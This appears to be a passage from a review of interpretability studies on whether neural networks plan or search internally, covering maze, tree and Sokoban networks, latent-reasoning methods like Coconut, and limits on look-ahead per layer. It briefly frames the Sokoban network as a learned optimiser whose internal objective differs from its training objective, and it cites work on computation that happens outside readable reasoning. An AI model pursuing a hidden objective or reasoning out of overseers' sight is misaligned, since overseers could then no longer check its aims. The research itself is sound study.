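The results also don't establish how large a model must be to plan. Steering shifted the choice of article in models with 1 billion parameters, but Qwen-3 models needed about 14 billion to choose "an" reliably without steering. In the smaller Qwen-3 models, the planned noun may be active but too weak to override the tendency to write "a". When the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters failed to write "an" where it was needed, they had far fewer active features for the noun than when they succeeded.

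Hanna and Ameisen suggest that planning appears late because it is hard to learn. A model has to represent the later word and learn what should come before it, which differs from task to task. They add that teacher forcing may reduce the pressure to learn this, and that reinforcement learning on a model's own output might increase it, since the model has to continue from its own mistakes. Later training has had mixed effects. Instruction-tuned models did better on rhymes and on the programming tasks labelled as planning, but in Qwen-3 the versions without instruction tuning were slightly better at choosing between "a" and "an".

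The causal evidence from open models is strongest for planning one or two words ahead. In couplets, the rhyme sound is available from the start of the second line, but the Qwen circuits and the two heads in Gemma2 9B use it mainly towards the end. The open models in these studies have at most 70 billion parameters, so we can't infer from them how far ahead the largest current models plan. The clearest cases of a particular word shaping a line from its beginning still come from Anthropic's closed models.

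## What small networks trained on mazes, trees and Sokoban compute

The rhyme experiments show where a later word has an effect, but not the whole procedure by which a model chooses that word. Researchers can get closer to finding that procedure by studying small networks that do a single task. They have chosen tasks for which search is an obvious method: finding a way through a maze, finding a path down a tree, and solving the puzzle game Sokoban. The networks have between one and twenty million parameters, and in some of them researchers can follow the computation from the input to the chosen move.

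### A map of a maze

In *Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers*, Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on mazes written as text. The prompt lists every open passage between neighbouring cells, then gives the start and the target, and the model writes the path one cell at a time. The passages come in random order, so the model has to work out the layout.

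The researchers trained one probe for each possible wall on their best model's activations at the token that opens the answer. The probes could reconstruct almost the whole maze from that token alone, most accurately at layer 2. In a smaller model, the researchers also found what they call adjacency heads, which attend to the cells one open passage away from the current one. Both findings are correlational. In new 6×6 mazes, the best model reached the target 99.2% of the time, but only 84.0% of its paths avoided passing through a wall.

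*Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks* (Spies, Edwards and colleagues, 2024) tested whether such a map affects the path. The researchers trained two larger transformers and looked for features that each represent one passage. In the first layer, some attention heads gather the two cells of each passage at the semicolon that ends its entry in the list, and the features are active there. Switching on the feature for a passage that wasn't in the maze could make the model write a path through it. Switching off the feature for a real passage worked less well.

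One of the two models could not solve mazes whose prompts listed more passages than it had seen in training. But when Spies and colleagues added a passage by switching on the feature that represents it, the model used that passage in 35% of cases. So the rest of the network can sometimes use a larger map than the model can build from a prompt.

A model with a map of the maze still has to choose a path, and it might do that without searching. An accurate map includes both passages at a fork, even if only one leads to the target, and it is the same map wherever the target is. To choose between the passages, the model could follow both and compare where they end, trace a route back from the target, or rule out dead ends until one route remains. It could also take whichever open passage points roughly towards the target. Adding a passage to the map could change the path under any of these methods,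 so the interventions don't show which one the model uses. The adjacency heads pick out possible next cells, which is a weak form of the first mark of search, but neither study shows the model computing or comparing what lies beyond those cells.

### Climbing a tree from the goal

Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, worked out how a transformer solves a similar task. The transformer has six layers with one attention head each, and 1.2 million parameters. The prompt lists the edges of a tree with 16 nodes, then gives a goal at the end of a branch and the root at the top. The network has to write the path from the root to the goal. After training on 150,000 trees, it wrote the whole path correctly for 99.7% of 15,000 new trees, far too many for memorisation to explain.

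Here is a smaller tree, with root 9 and goal 1.

```
         9
       ↙   ↘
      4     7
     ↙ ↘     ↘
    2   6     5
        ↓
        1
```

The network's input contains only the edges (4→6, 9→7, 6→1, 9→4, 7→5, 4→2), the goal and the root. In the first layer, the attention head combines the two ends of each edge, so that the position of the 1 in "6→1" also contains the 6. It also copies the goal to the last position, where the network will predict the next node. In each later layer, the head at the last position finds the edge that ends at the current node and copies the node where that edge starts. Brinkmann and colleagues call these deduction heads, and the procedure backward chaining.

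| Layer | Edge found | Node added at the last position |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 1, the goal |
| 2 | 6→1 | 6 |
| 3 | 4→6 | 4 |
| 4 | 9→4 | 9, the current node |

The chain has reached the current node, so the network writes 4, the node just below it. In the next forward pass, the network works up from the goal again, this time as far as 4, and writes 6. The chain never includes 2, 7 or 5.

The researchers tested this account with causal scrubbing, a strict form of activation patching. If the head in layer 3 supplies only the node two edges above the goal, its output should be interchangeable between any two trees that have the same node in that place. They swapped the outputs between such trees and calculated how much of the network's performance survived:

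$$\frac{L_{\text{scrubbed}} - L_{\text{random}}}{L_{\text{model}} - L_{\text{random}}}$$

The L terms are the prediction errors of the network after the swap, of a guess that treats all tokens as equally likely, and of the intact network. The result is 1 if the swap does no harm and 0 if it leaves the network no better than guessing. For paths of up to five edges, which is also the most that five deduction heads can climb, the result was close to 1.

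For longer paths, the network prepares pieces of the route in parallel. As working memory, it uses prompt positions whose contents later layers no longer need, such as commas. At each of these positions, it picks a node and climbs from there. It builds these pieces before the goal appears in the prompt, so it can't choose them to fit the goal. If the chain from the goal reaches a node where a stored piece begins, the last layers can join the two. Replacing the stored pieces with pieces from other trees had no effect on performance for paths of up to four edges and hardly any at five, but clearly hurt performance on longer paths.

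When this isn't enough either, the network uses a rule of thumb. The heads in the last two layers attend to every edge except those that leave the current node. Each of these edges lowers the score of the node it ends at and raises the score of the node it starts from. If all edges counted equally in the example, 4 would get +2 because two edges leave it, 7 would get +1, 6 would get 0, and the three nodes at the ends of branches would get −1 each. The rule therefore favours children of the current node that have children of their own.

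Backward chaining, like tracing a path back through a star graph, is look-ahead but lacks the first mark of search, because each node has only one parent. In a maze, by contrast, passages run both ways, so a route traced back from the target would meet forks. The rule of thumb is slightly more like search than the main algorithm is, because it scores rival children differently depending on whether anything follows them. However, it looks only one step further and ignores where the goal is.

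The network learned all this from next-token prediction, which had failed on star graphs. Training probably succeeded here because random trees have forks at every distance from the goal. When the fork is just above the goal, climbing a single edge gives the right answer, so learning that first step improves the network's predictions before it has learned the rest.

Writing the steps out is an alternative to adding layers. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) studies the same kind of task in single-layer transformers, which can write the path from the goal up to the root as a chain of thought, then write it in reverse.

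### Plans in a Sokoban network

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes around a warehouse until each is on a target. The player can't pull a box, so one push may make the puzzle unsolvable. Most of the research concerns DRC, a network design from 2019, in a version with about 1.3 million parameters. Its three layers run three times before every move, and it carries its activations over from one move to the next.

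The network was trained with rewards of 10 points for solving a level and 1 point for putting a box on a target, and a penalty of 0.1 for every step. It was given no model of the game, no search procedure and no stronger player's moves to copy. This makes it a cleaner test than Leela of whether search can emerge in training, because Leela learned from the results of a search.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained probes on a Sokoban network's activations to predict, for each square, whether a box would later leave it and in which direction. The predictions, drawn as arrows on the board, usually form connected routes from boxes to targets. Probes given only the board did far worse, so the network must have computed most of this information itself. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent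 neural network that plays Sokoban*, used similar probes to predict more than 90% of box moves 50 steps in advance on hard levels.

To find out whether the network follows these plans, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route, which the network normally takes, and a long one. They added the probe's vector for "never" to the squares of the short route, and the vector for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. Adding these vectors in the third layer made the network walk the long way in 98.8% of levels and push a box the long way in 80.6%. With random vectors of similar size, the figures were 27.8% and 4.1%.

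Steering was less reliable on the hard levels, where changing a box's planned direction made the network move to match in 49.3% of cases. The rate rose to 82.5% when the researchers tried every other direction and counted a case as a success if any of them worked. When they stopped intervening, the network usually went back to a better plan, so it does not just compute a plan once and carry it out.

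Bush and colleagues also watched the plans form. Routes grow forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, several at a time, until they meet, and some then change. In one level, the network first planned to push a box down a corridor to the nearest target, which would have blocked its way to another box. Within a few rounds of computation, it switched to a longer route that left the corridor open. In other levels, it planned to push two boxes to the same target, then redirected one of them. When the researchers added a wall across a planned route, the network found another way round. The researchers chose these examples to illustrate the behaviour, and an improvement in a plan doesn't by itself show what caused it.

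### How the network chooses a route

The network's weights provide more direct evidence. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) read the network's plan without probes. The network has 96 channels, each a grid of numbers that corresponds to the board, and 59 of them store future moves. In a "box right" channel, for example, a high number at a square means that a box will later move right from there. Erasing what these 59 channels had stored from earlier steps reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37.

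The connections between channels extend the routes. A high number in the "box right" channel raises the number at the next square to the right, where the box would be after that move. Other connections extend routes backward from a target, and weaker ones let a route turn a corner. Walls stop a route from extending through them by producing negative numbers. The connections thus encode how each move changes a box's position, which is the second mark of search.

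The first mark is clearest in a level where a box can reach its target equally well by going right then down or down then right. Both routes are active at the start, but at the box's square the channels for the two directions inhibit each other, and the slightly stronger one soon suppresses the other. When the researchers removed the connections between the two channels, both routes stayed active.

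One large level shows how the network evaluates a route. The network was tracing a route back from the target when it reached a fork. It went straight, because the connections for straight lines are stronger than those for turns, and hit a wall. The negative numbers at the wall then spread back along the route to the fork and weakened the direction the network had taken, so it switched to the other direction, which led to the solution. When the researchers made the numbers at the wall positive, the network kept to the first route and planned to push the box through the wall.

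This last experiment comes close to the best test for search, which is to change the value of the losing option. Changing only the outcome of the blocked route led the network to choose it.

So the Sokoban network shows all four marks, though its evaluation is crude. It loses 0.1 points for every step, but the numbers in the channels don't reflect the length of a route. It tends to choose shorter routes only because they finish growing first, and the researchers used this to make it take the longer of two paths. When two routes are otherwise equal, a built-in bias towards one direction can determine which one it takes.

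In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues concluded, with low confidence, that the same network does not search. They looked for a value attached to each plan and for several plans represented at once, and found neither. The later work explains that the network has no list of complete plans with a score for each, because it compares directions at individual squares, and the outcome of a route spreads back along it to the fork. Researchers who looked only for such a list in a language model could miss this kind of search too.

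Taufeeque and colleagues now describe the network as a learned optimiser in Hubinger and colleagues' sense. That description is right only if numbers that rise near targets and fall near walls count as an objective represented within the system. The numbers rank routes, and the network acts on the ranking. But the ranking leaves out the step penalty, so if it is an objective, it differs from the training objective, though harmlessly in this case.

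### Why extra time helps

The network solves more levels if it has time to compute before it moves. Taufeeque and colleagues made it stand still for six steps at the start of a level, and its success rate rose by 4.7%. In the levels it solved only with this extra time, it pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early when it wasn't made to wait.

This happens because a route extends by only a few squares in each round. Bush and colleagues tested this explanation on levels with a corridor that has a box and a target at the far end, and a second box beside a second target at the entrance. Pushing the box at the entrance onto its target earns an immediate reward but blocks the corridor. The network solved at least half of the levels with no extra steps when the corridor was 2 squares long, but needed three extra steps to do so when it was 14 squares long. During these steps,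 the probes showed the planned route growing back from the far end, and the network's first move changed once the route reached the entrance.

Training on reward alone evidently also taught the network to delay on its own while its plan is unfinished. Early in a level, it sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, even though every step loses points. Its plans are worse than usual when it starts such a circle, and improve faster than usual while it walks. Making the network wait six steps at the start removed about three quarters of the early circles. Networks trained with the option to wait, at a smaller penalty than moving, replaced many of their circles with waiting.

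### How far this carries over to language models

The Sokoban network applies the same connections repeatedly, and each round starts from the route the previous round produced, so a single learned step can build a long route. But on zigzag levels of 16×16 squares or more, the network failed however many rounds it ran, until the researchers strengthened the connections that extend a route.

A standard language model can't loop like this within a forward pass. The tree network had to learn a separate copy of its climbing step for each layer, so its main chain stops after five edges.

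But a short search may not need loops. Bush and colleagues also trained a Sokoban network with 24 blocks of layers and no recurrence. Probes for its box routes became more accurate up to about the tenth block, and its plans seemed to grow from both ends and to change when they ran into problems. In two of the four example levels, the network had a complete plan by the tenth block. This evidence is preliminary, and nobody has traced how that network's weights compare routes.

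These tasks differ from ordinary text in ways that favour search. The prompt or board contains every relevant fact, and the goal is explicit. Bush and colleagues point out that Sokoban is unusually well suited to working from both ends because the start and finish are obvious. A request for a story or an explanation doesn't give a language model a final sentence to work back from. The small networks are also trained only on these tasks, so a procedure for finding routes helps them in almost every training example. A language model has to predict all kinds of text, and it can continue most of it well without comparing outcomes. Brinkmann and colleagues say it is unclear whether models trained on natural language would solve even the tree task in the same way.

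The small networks show that ordinary training can produce these procedures without anyone designing them. A network trained only on rewards learned to extend alternative routes, weaken those with bad outcomes and settle on one. A transformer trained on next-token prediction learned a look-ahead algorithm that works on new problems. But the network that compares alternatives is the least like a language model. The tree network has the same architecture and training objective as a language model, but it learned its main algorithm on a task where working backwards from the goal leaves no alternatives to compare.

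## Do language models hold several continuations and compare them?

The Sokoban network follows rival routes and drops those that end badly. A language model might do the same with continuations, but two simpler things can look like a comparison. Suppose a model has read that the ferry to an island doesn't run in winter, and is now completing the sentence "In January, you can get there by". It gives "plane" a probability of 70% and "ferry" 20%.

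These figures are a probability distribution over next tokens, which every language model produces at every step, whether or not it looks ahead. The model might also represent later outcomes, such as an arrival at the airport for "plane" and a closed harbour for "ferry", but only comparing them would meet all four marks of search. In a comparison, the model would prefer "plane" because it rated the closed harbour as worse than the airport. If an experimenter then raised the harbour's rating inside the model and changed nothing about the plane, "ferry" would become more likely.

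Researchers can measure the spread over later outcomes without examining a model's internals, by sampling many continuations of the same text. *The Language Model Understood the Prompt was Ambiguous* (2021) does this with ambiguous sentences. "While the man hunted the deer", for example, could continue with "his wife slept" or with "ran into the woods". The share of continuations that fit each reading indicates how much probability the model gives it, and models often produced continuations that fit more than one reading. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024) tracks the likely final answers of GPT-3.5 as it generates text, and reports that an uncertain answer sometimes becomes a confident one suddenly, after a single token.

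Neither result shows that a model represents the possible endings before it writes one. A model could reach two endings equally often because a random draw picks one of two words and the model continues from that word.

### Traces of the path not taken

*Internal Planning in Language Models*, by Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues, looks for alternative continuations in a model's activations. The researchers call a planner "branch-aware" if it holds several plausible continuations and compares them before committing to one. Their experiment tests only whether the continuations are present, not whether the model compares them.

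Researchers trained transformers of about 125 million parameters to find paths through random graphs. The start is always node 1 and the goal is always node 2. Each graph contains two correct paths of equal length and at least one decoy path of the same length that ends at a different node. For example, the correct paths might be 1→11→8→2 and 1→17→13→2, and the decoy 1→23→7→9. The network may answer with either correct path.

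While reading such a prompt, the network computes about 590,000 numbers in the layers before the last, far too many to relate directly to a path. The researchers therefore trained an auxiliary network to replace them all with one of 256 codes, from which a decoder has to rebuild the original numbers as well as it can. They gave each path a code in a similar way. Then they counted how often each code for the computation, a, occurred together with each code for a path, b, and calculated the mutual information:

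$$I(A;B) = \sum_{a}\sum_{b} p(a,b)\,\log\frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}$$

Mutual information measures how much knowing one code reduces the uncertainty about the other. Suppose the computation and the path each have two equally common codes. If code 1 for the computation always occurs with code 1 for the path, and code 2 with code 2, the mutual information is 1 bit. If the codes match 90% of the time, it is about 0.53 bits, and if they match half the time, it is zero.

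This avoids the risk that a trained probe computes the answer itself. But the codes discard most of the detail, so the figures are useful only for comparison with one another. The codes ranked the cases correctly on artificial data with known mutual information.

Ustaomeroglu and colleagues first measured how much the computation on the prompt reveals about each later token. In sentences from an artificial grammar, this amount fell to about a fifth of its starting value by the tenth token. In path-finding it stayed high, and on short paths it was higher for the second node after the start than for the first. They think the network may be working backwards from the goal. In ordinary web text, they examined only where information about the coming tokens is concentrated, and found it mostly in the last layers and the most recent tokens. They did not look for alternative continuations in the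 grammar or the web text.

For graphs that a network solved, the researchers compared how much its computation revealed about the correct path the network didn't write and about the decoy. A ratio above 1 means the computation revealed more about the unwritten correct path than about the decoy. Some networks were trained to predict only the next token, and others to predict two tokens at once.

| Path length | Training | Unused path / decoy | Graphs solved |
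|---|---|---|---|
| 4 nodes | Next token | 7.60 | 92% |
| 4 nodes | Two tokens | 6.29 | 88% |
| 6 nodes | Next token | 1.45 | 60% |
| 6 nodes | Two tokens | 1.82 | 85% |

The unused path leaves a trace in every case. The measured trace is weaker for long paths than for short ones, but this difference is hard to interpret because the researchers used one code for a whole short path and averaged over the separate nodes of a long one.

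A trace like this is not a comparison, because the two correct paths are equally good and the network gains nothing by rating one against the other. A search would have to reject the decoy, but the computation contains relatively little information about it. A network that followed every branch from the start and then discarded the bad ones would have to represent the decoy at some stage, which would push the ratio towards 1. Tracing back from the goal would reach both correct paths without following the decoy, so it would give a high ratio without rejecting any candidate.

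The trace might come from the network's probabilities for the next token. Either path could be the answer in training, so a good network should give both 11 and 17 a reasonable probability as the node after 1. Its activations would then contain the first node of the path it doesn't take, which could raise the ratio even if they contained nothing about the rest of that path. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues did not change any activations, so their results also don't show whether the unused path affects the output.

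### Reasoning in vectors instead of words

A model that reasons in writing has to choose one token at a time, even when several are plausible. In *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) proposed a method called Coconut that postpones this choice. It feeds the vector from the model's last layer back into the first layer as the input for the next position, instead of turning it into a token. This repeats a set number of times before the model answers in words. Such a vector, which they call a continuous thought, could in principle carry several options at once.

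The model first learns from solutions with written reasoning. Training then replaces the first written step with a continuous thought, later the first two steps, and so on until no written steps remain. The training loss counts only errors in the remaining text, so the continuous thoughts can contain whatever helps the model predict that text.

Hao and colleagues tested this on ProsQA, a set of logic puzzles with invented categories. For example, the model might be told that every dax is a wug, every dax is a zug and every wug is a blicket, and then have to decide whether Rex, a dax, is a blicket or a gorple. Each puzzle amounts to finding a route through a graph of categories. GPT-2 solved 97.0% of the puzzles with Coconut and 77.5% with written reasoning.

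In one puzzle, Alex belonged directly to four categories, including "lempus" and "grimpus". When the researchers made the model switch to words after one continuous thought, "lempus" had the highest probability, at 33%. After two continuous thoughts, the model gave "rorpus", which can be reached from "grimpus", a probability of 87%. A model that kept only the most probable category at each step would have continued from "lempus".

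Hao and colleagues interpret the probabilities as the model's estimates of how likely each category is to lead to the answer. They compare this to breadth-first search, an algorithm that explores everything one step from the start, then everything two steps away, and so on. But the 33% and 87% are next-word probabilities, which would change in the same way whether the model had followed both branches or had found the answer by some other route and become more confident in it.

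### A small worked frontier

Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning by Superposition*, proved that a transformer with only two layers can carry out a breadth-first search this way. Take a graph with the edges A→B, A→C, B→D, C→E and F→G, and ask whether A leads to E or to G. Each node v has its own vector u_v, of length 1 and at right angles to all the others. After c steps, the continuous thought is

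$$t_c = \frac{1}{\sqrt{|V_c|}}\sum_{v\in V_c} u_v$$

where V_c is the set of nodes within c steps of the start. Zhu and colleagues call such a sum a superposition.

| Continuous thought | Nodes in the sum | Amount of E | Amount of G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | A | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | A, B, C | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | A, B, C, D, E | 0.45 | 0 |

The first layer copies the two ends of each edge to the marker that follows that edge in the prompt. In the second layer, the current thought attends to every edge that starts at one of its nodes, which adds the nodes at the other ends of those edges to the sum. The MLP then removes weak noise and gives all the nodes equal weight. To answer, the network compares how much of E and of G the last thought contains, and chooses E.

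With continuous thoughts, the number of steps need only match the longest distance between connected nodes. When a transformer of fixed depth reasons in writing, the steps in the best known method grow with the square of the number of nodes. Zhu and colleagues haven't proved that written reasoning needs more steps than continuous thoughts do.

This construction is a limited search. It represents several nodes, computes what follows from each, and chooses by comparing the two possible answers. But the question supplies those two answers, and every node has equal weight until the end. The second thought in the example contains C and E but doesn't record that C led to E. It shows that A leads to E, but it doesn't by itself identify the first step, which a model would need to choose its next word.

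Zhu and colleagues then trained a two-layer network from scratch on a selection of ProsQA puzzles. It solved nearly all of them with continuous thoughts, while networks that used written reasoning solved about 75% with two layers and 83% with twelve. Its continuous thoughts were most similar to the vectors of nodes it could already have reached, as the theory predicts. While computing the first thought, it gave edges from reachable nodes an average attention score of 2.12, compared with 0.04 for other edges.

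Unlike the construction, the trained network did not treat all reachable nodes equally. By the fourth thought, the average score for edges from reachable nodes was only 0.29, but the score for edges on the correct route was 2.23. This preference might come from the training solutions, which always showed the correct route. But a second network, whose intermediate training targets were random nodes at the right distance, also favoured the correct route. The network may be rating nodes as it goes, though Zhu and colleagues do not explain the second result.

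*Emergence of Superposition* (2025) offers a theory of why the network keeps several candidate nodes at once. In a simplified version of the network, training strengthens the match between the current thought and the edges that continue from it, but only up to a limit. The network therefore doesn't put all its attention on one edge.

### Early answers and partial chains

Hao and colleagues had already reported that GPT-2 can solve most ProsQA puzzles without continuous thoughts, which is evidence against the thoughts carrying out the search. When they kept the gradual training but replaced the continuous thoughts with identical filler tokens, GPT-2 still solved 96.6% of the puzzles. With nothing in their place, it solved 95.5%.

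In *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026) tested this more directly with GPT-2 and a Llama model of 1 billion parameters. They trained both models with Coconut and with CODI, another method for reasoning in vectors, which teaches a model to match the internal state it would have had after reasoning in writing. They then cut short the six continuous thoughts the models normally used. On ProsQA and a similar set of puzzles, the models usually reached the same answer without any of these thoughts. Models that reasoned in writing needed between 47% and 98% of their reasoning tokens to do the same.

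The advantage over models that answer immediately also came mostly from training. Dilgren and Wiegreffe trained each model to answer in three ways: immediately, after written reasoning, or after continuous thoughts. On the logic puzzles, the Coconut models did equally well with and without continuous thoughts, and the CODI models' scores changed by at most 0.4 percentage points. This contradicts the claim that the models need to search in their continuous thoughts to solve the puzzles. They add that the models could still search in some way while processing the prompt.

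On arithmetic problems, however, the models did need some of their continuous thoughts, and Dilgren and Wiegreffe could usually read a correct solution from them. One problem asked for the total time spent on three crosswords at 10 minutes each and eight sudokus at 5 minutes each, and the thoughts contained 30, 40 and the total, 70. The researchers found such a complete solution in 65% to 93% of the problems a model got right, depending on the model. The models seem to have worked through one expected solution, as they would have done in writing.

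The network that Zhu and colleagues trained may be a real exception. Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026), in *The Illusion of Superposition?*, compared networks trained from scratch with language models pretrained on ordinary text. Removing the continuous thoughts lowered the pretrained models' accuracy by at most one percentage point. Their thoughts pointed mainly to the final answer from the first step, so these models had apparently found it in a single forward pass and then copied it from step to step. But the accuracy of a two-layer network trained from scratch fell from 94.5% to 13.8%, and its thoughts did contain both the correct next step and wrong neighbours. Guessing between two answers would give about 50%, so removing the thoughts may also have disrupted the network in other ways. In an eight-layer network, accuracy fell only to 53.0%.

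Rizvi-Martel and colleagues also tried to give unmodified language models several options at once. At each reasoning step, they fed the model a weighted average of the possible next tokens instead of a single token. In QwQ-32B, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, this hardly changed the activations, and the options seemed to collapse into one within the first few layers. The researchers think that training on next-token prediction teaches a model to commit to one token.

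This was a weak test of how a model would handle two serious alternatives, because the averages were, overall, only about as mixed as 96% of one token and 4% of another. Where the mixture was more even, the uncertainty was usually over a preposition or a punctuation mark rather than over how to solve the problem.

Vectors may also fail to carry a long calculation even when there is only one path. In *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, Liang and Pan (2026) trained a small CODI network on chains of arithmetic. Each step multiplies the last result by a new number, adds 1 and keeps the remainder after dividing by 50. With 7, 3 and 4, the first step gives 7 × 3 + 1 = 22, and the second gives 22 × 4 + 1 = 89, which leaves 39.

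For chains of two steps, the researchers could read the intermediate result, 22 in this example, from the continuous thoughts. They then gave the network a wrong second number and patched in activations from a correct run. Patching the earlier layers restored the right answer about 80% of the time at the first continuous thought and about 70% at the second. Patching the later thoughts had no effect. The last number in the chain went straight to the answer without passing through the continuous thoughts. With three steps, both intermediate results were readable, but with four or more, usually only the last one or two were.

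Liang and Pan attribute this partly to the arithmetic. Multiplying by 10 and dividing by 50, for example, leaves one of only five remainders, so most of the earlier calculation no longer matters and the network can skip it. When they used prime numbers in place of 50, which mostly prevents this loss of information, accuracy fell and the signs of step-by-step reasoning largely disappeared. These chains never branch, so they don't test for search directly, but a breadth-first search also has to carry more results from one step to the next than these chains do.

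### Changing the option the model rejects

Evidence that a language model compares continuations would have to come from intervening on a continuation the model doesn't choose, as Cruz's chess experiment did. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have done this in an ordinary language model, though two from 2026 come close.

In *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, Rastogi (2026) had six open models choose between candidates described in short profiles and explain their choices. A model might reject a film because its profile named no director. Adding the missing fact changed the model's choice more often than adding an irrelevant sentence of the same length (odds ratio 3.57, 95% interval 1.54 to 8.26), so the facts about a rejected candidate seem to matter. But the effect reversed when Rastogi measured the probabilities of a one-token answer instead of letting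 the models write freely. The candidates were also already in the prompt, so a model could weigh the facts about each without working out any continuation.

Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, intervened on something closer to an internal evaluation. They trained a probe to estimate the chance that a model would end up with the right answer if it continued from the text so far:

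$$V(s_t) = \mathbb{E}\left[r(s_T)\mid s_t\right]$$

Here s_t is the text at step t, and r is 1 if the finished answer is correct and 0 otherwise. The probe needed less than 1% of the numbers in the model's residual stream. The researchers call these numbers "value neurons". In a model with 7 billion parameters, they set the top 1% to zero in one layer at a time, from layer 2 to layer 5. Accuracy on a set of maths problems fell from 75.2% to between 1.2% and 37.0%, depending on the layer, while zeroing random numbers had little effect. They also tested factual recall after zeroing the top 1% in layer 2, and it changed by less than four percentage points.

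These numbers could be part of how the model tracks its progress, but the experiment doesn't show that it compares continuations. The probe rates only the text written so far. The chance of success also depends partly on how hard the question is, which a model can estimate without looking ahead. It is plausible that the probe is detecting difficulty in layers this early, where the model has had little chance to work out any continuation. Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou call their evidence preliminary and point out that some of the value neurons may just be unusually large numbers in the residual stream, which might serve other purposes.

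Setting the numbers to zero also can't show whether the model is making a comparison, because doing so could disrupt anything else the numbers are used for. A more specific test would raise the estimate for one possible next step and check whether the model then takes that step. A negative result might not rule out a comparison, since Leela's late layers sometimes override a winning line that earlier layers have found.

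## How many steps ahead one forward pass can look

A model that compared continuations would still have to work out where each one leads, and a single forward pass can compute only a limited number of steps. The model may have too few layers to compute the answer even with ideal weights, training may never find those weights, or the trained model may follow the right procedure for a few steps and then make mistakes. Researchers have mostly studied these limits on graph puzzles, where they can set the number of steps exactly. Eight layers are enough in principle to look 33 steps ahead, but one eight-layer transformer learned to look only three steps ahead.

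### How the reach can double with each layer

The transformer that Brinkmann and colleagues studied climbed its tree one edge per layer. A network can go much faster if it collects information at every node in the graph at the same time. Suppose the network is at S, has to reach E, and must choose between A and P.

```
      A → B → C → D → E
    ↗
  S
    ↘
      P → Q → R → T → U
```

The network first stores at each node a set containing only the next node along. Each later layer expands every node's set by adding the sets of all the nodes already in it.

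| Stage | Reach | Stored at A | Stored at C | Stored at P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edges read | 1 step | B | D | Q |
| First merge | 2 steps | B, C | D, E | Q, R |
| Second merge | 4 steps | B, C, D, E | D, E | Q, R, T, U |

After the second merge, A's set contains E and P's does not, so the network moves to A. A third merge would cover eight steps and a fourth would cover sixteen. This is a small, wide search in which the network represents both candidates, computes where each leads, and chooses between them with only a yes-or-no check for the goal.

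A chain of dependent steps can be no longer than the stack of layers. Path merging avoids the need for a long chain because the pieces of a path can be joined in any order. For example, the network can compute that C leads to E before it computes that A leads to C. In many other calculations, each step needs the previous result. *Ceiling of a Task*, a theoretical work on when transformers can do without written reasoning, concludes that no training method can compress such serial reasoning into a few internal steps.

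In *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, Ma and Sojoudi (2026) prove how many layers are enough for a given reach. In their construction, the first layer copies the ends of each edge, and the goal, to where the network needs them. The second layer stores each node's immediate neighbours. The last layer checks which neighbours of the current node can reach the goal. Every layer in between doubles the reach, so a network with k layers, where k is at least 3, can look ahead by

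$$L = 1 + 2^{k-3}$$

steps. The 1 is the move from the current node to its neighbour.

| Layers | Steps ahead |
|---|---|
| 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 5 |
| 8 | 33 |

The proof depends on assumptions that ordinary language models don't meet. Attention is unmasked, so each position can also read later ones. After the first layer, attention takes a simplified, linear form. The vector at each position has a separate entry for every node, so it must grow with the graph. The network also stores counts of routes instead of yes-or-no marks, and the number of bits the proof allows per count roughly doubles with every extra layer. For 40 layers, the formula gives about 137 billion steps, but each stored number could then take billions of bits.

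This network solves the problem over many forward passes by writing out a depth-first search. It moves from node to node, writes down each one, and turns back at dead ends. Look-ahead only helps it choose the next move. If no unvisited neighbour can reach the goal within L steps, the network takes the first unvisited neighbour on its list. It also ignores distance, so it may choose a neighbour that leads to the goal by a longer route even when another neighbour is the goal itself.

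Other designs give a different rate of growth. Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, studied a simplified transformer that has to decide which nodes of a graph are connected. With L layers, it can do this perfectly if no shortest path is longer than 3^L steps. They also prove that if the weights can't be negative, the network will fail on some graph with a shortest path of 3^L + 1 steps. The two- and three-layer versions they trained were reliable for distances of up to 9 and 27 steps respectively, as the theory predicts.

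If language models merged paths this efficiently, a few more layers would let them look many more steps ahead. But for serial calculations, each extra layer adds at most one step, and models have not become much deeper. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) estimated the longest chain of computation a model can perform without passing through readable text in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*. In open models, the length of this chain depends mostly on the number of layers and has grown slowly. They quote OpenAI's chief scientist, who said the depth of the company's frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

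### Learning from easy and hard cases together

A proof that suitable weights exist doesn't show that training will find them. Ma and Sojoudi's proof that training works covers only a two-layer version of their network, which writes out a depth-first search but doesn't look ahead. Even there, they fix the first layer by hand and use specially prepared training data.

In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers to look ahead and examined what the models had learned. The network receives a directed acyclic graph, a start node and a goal node, and has to name the next node on a path from the start to the goal. In random graphs, the network rarely needs to look more than one or two steps ahead. A six-layer network trained on such graphs did badly on problems that required looking five steps ahead, even though its training had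 included some.

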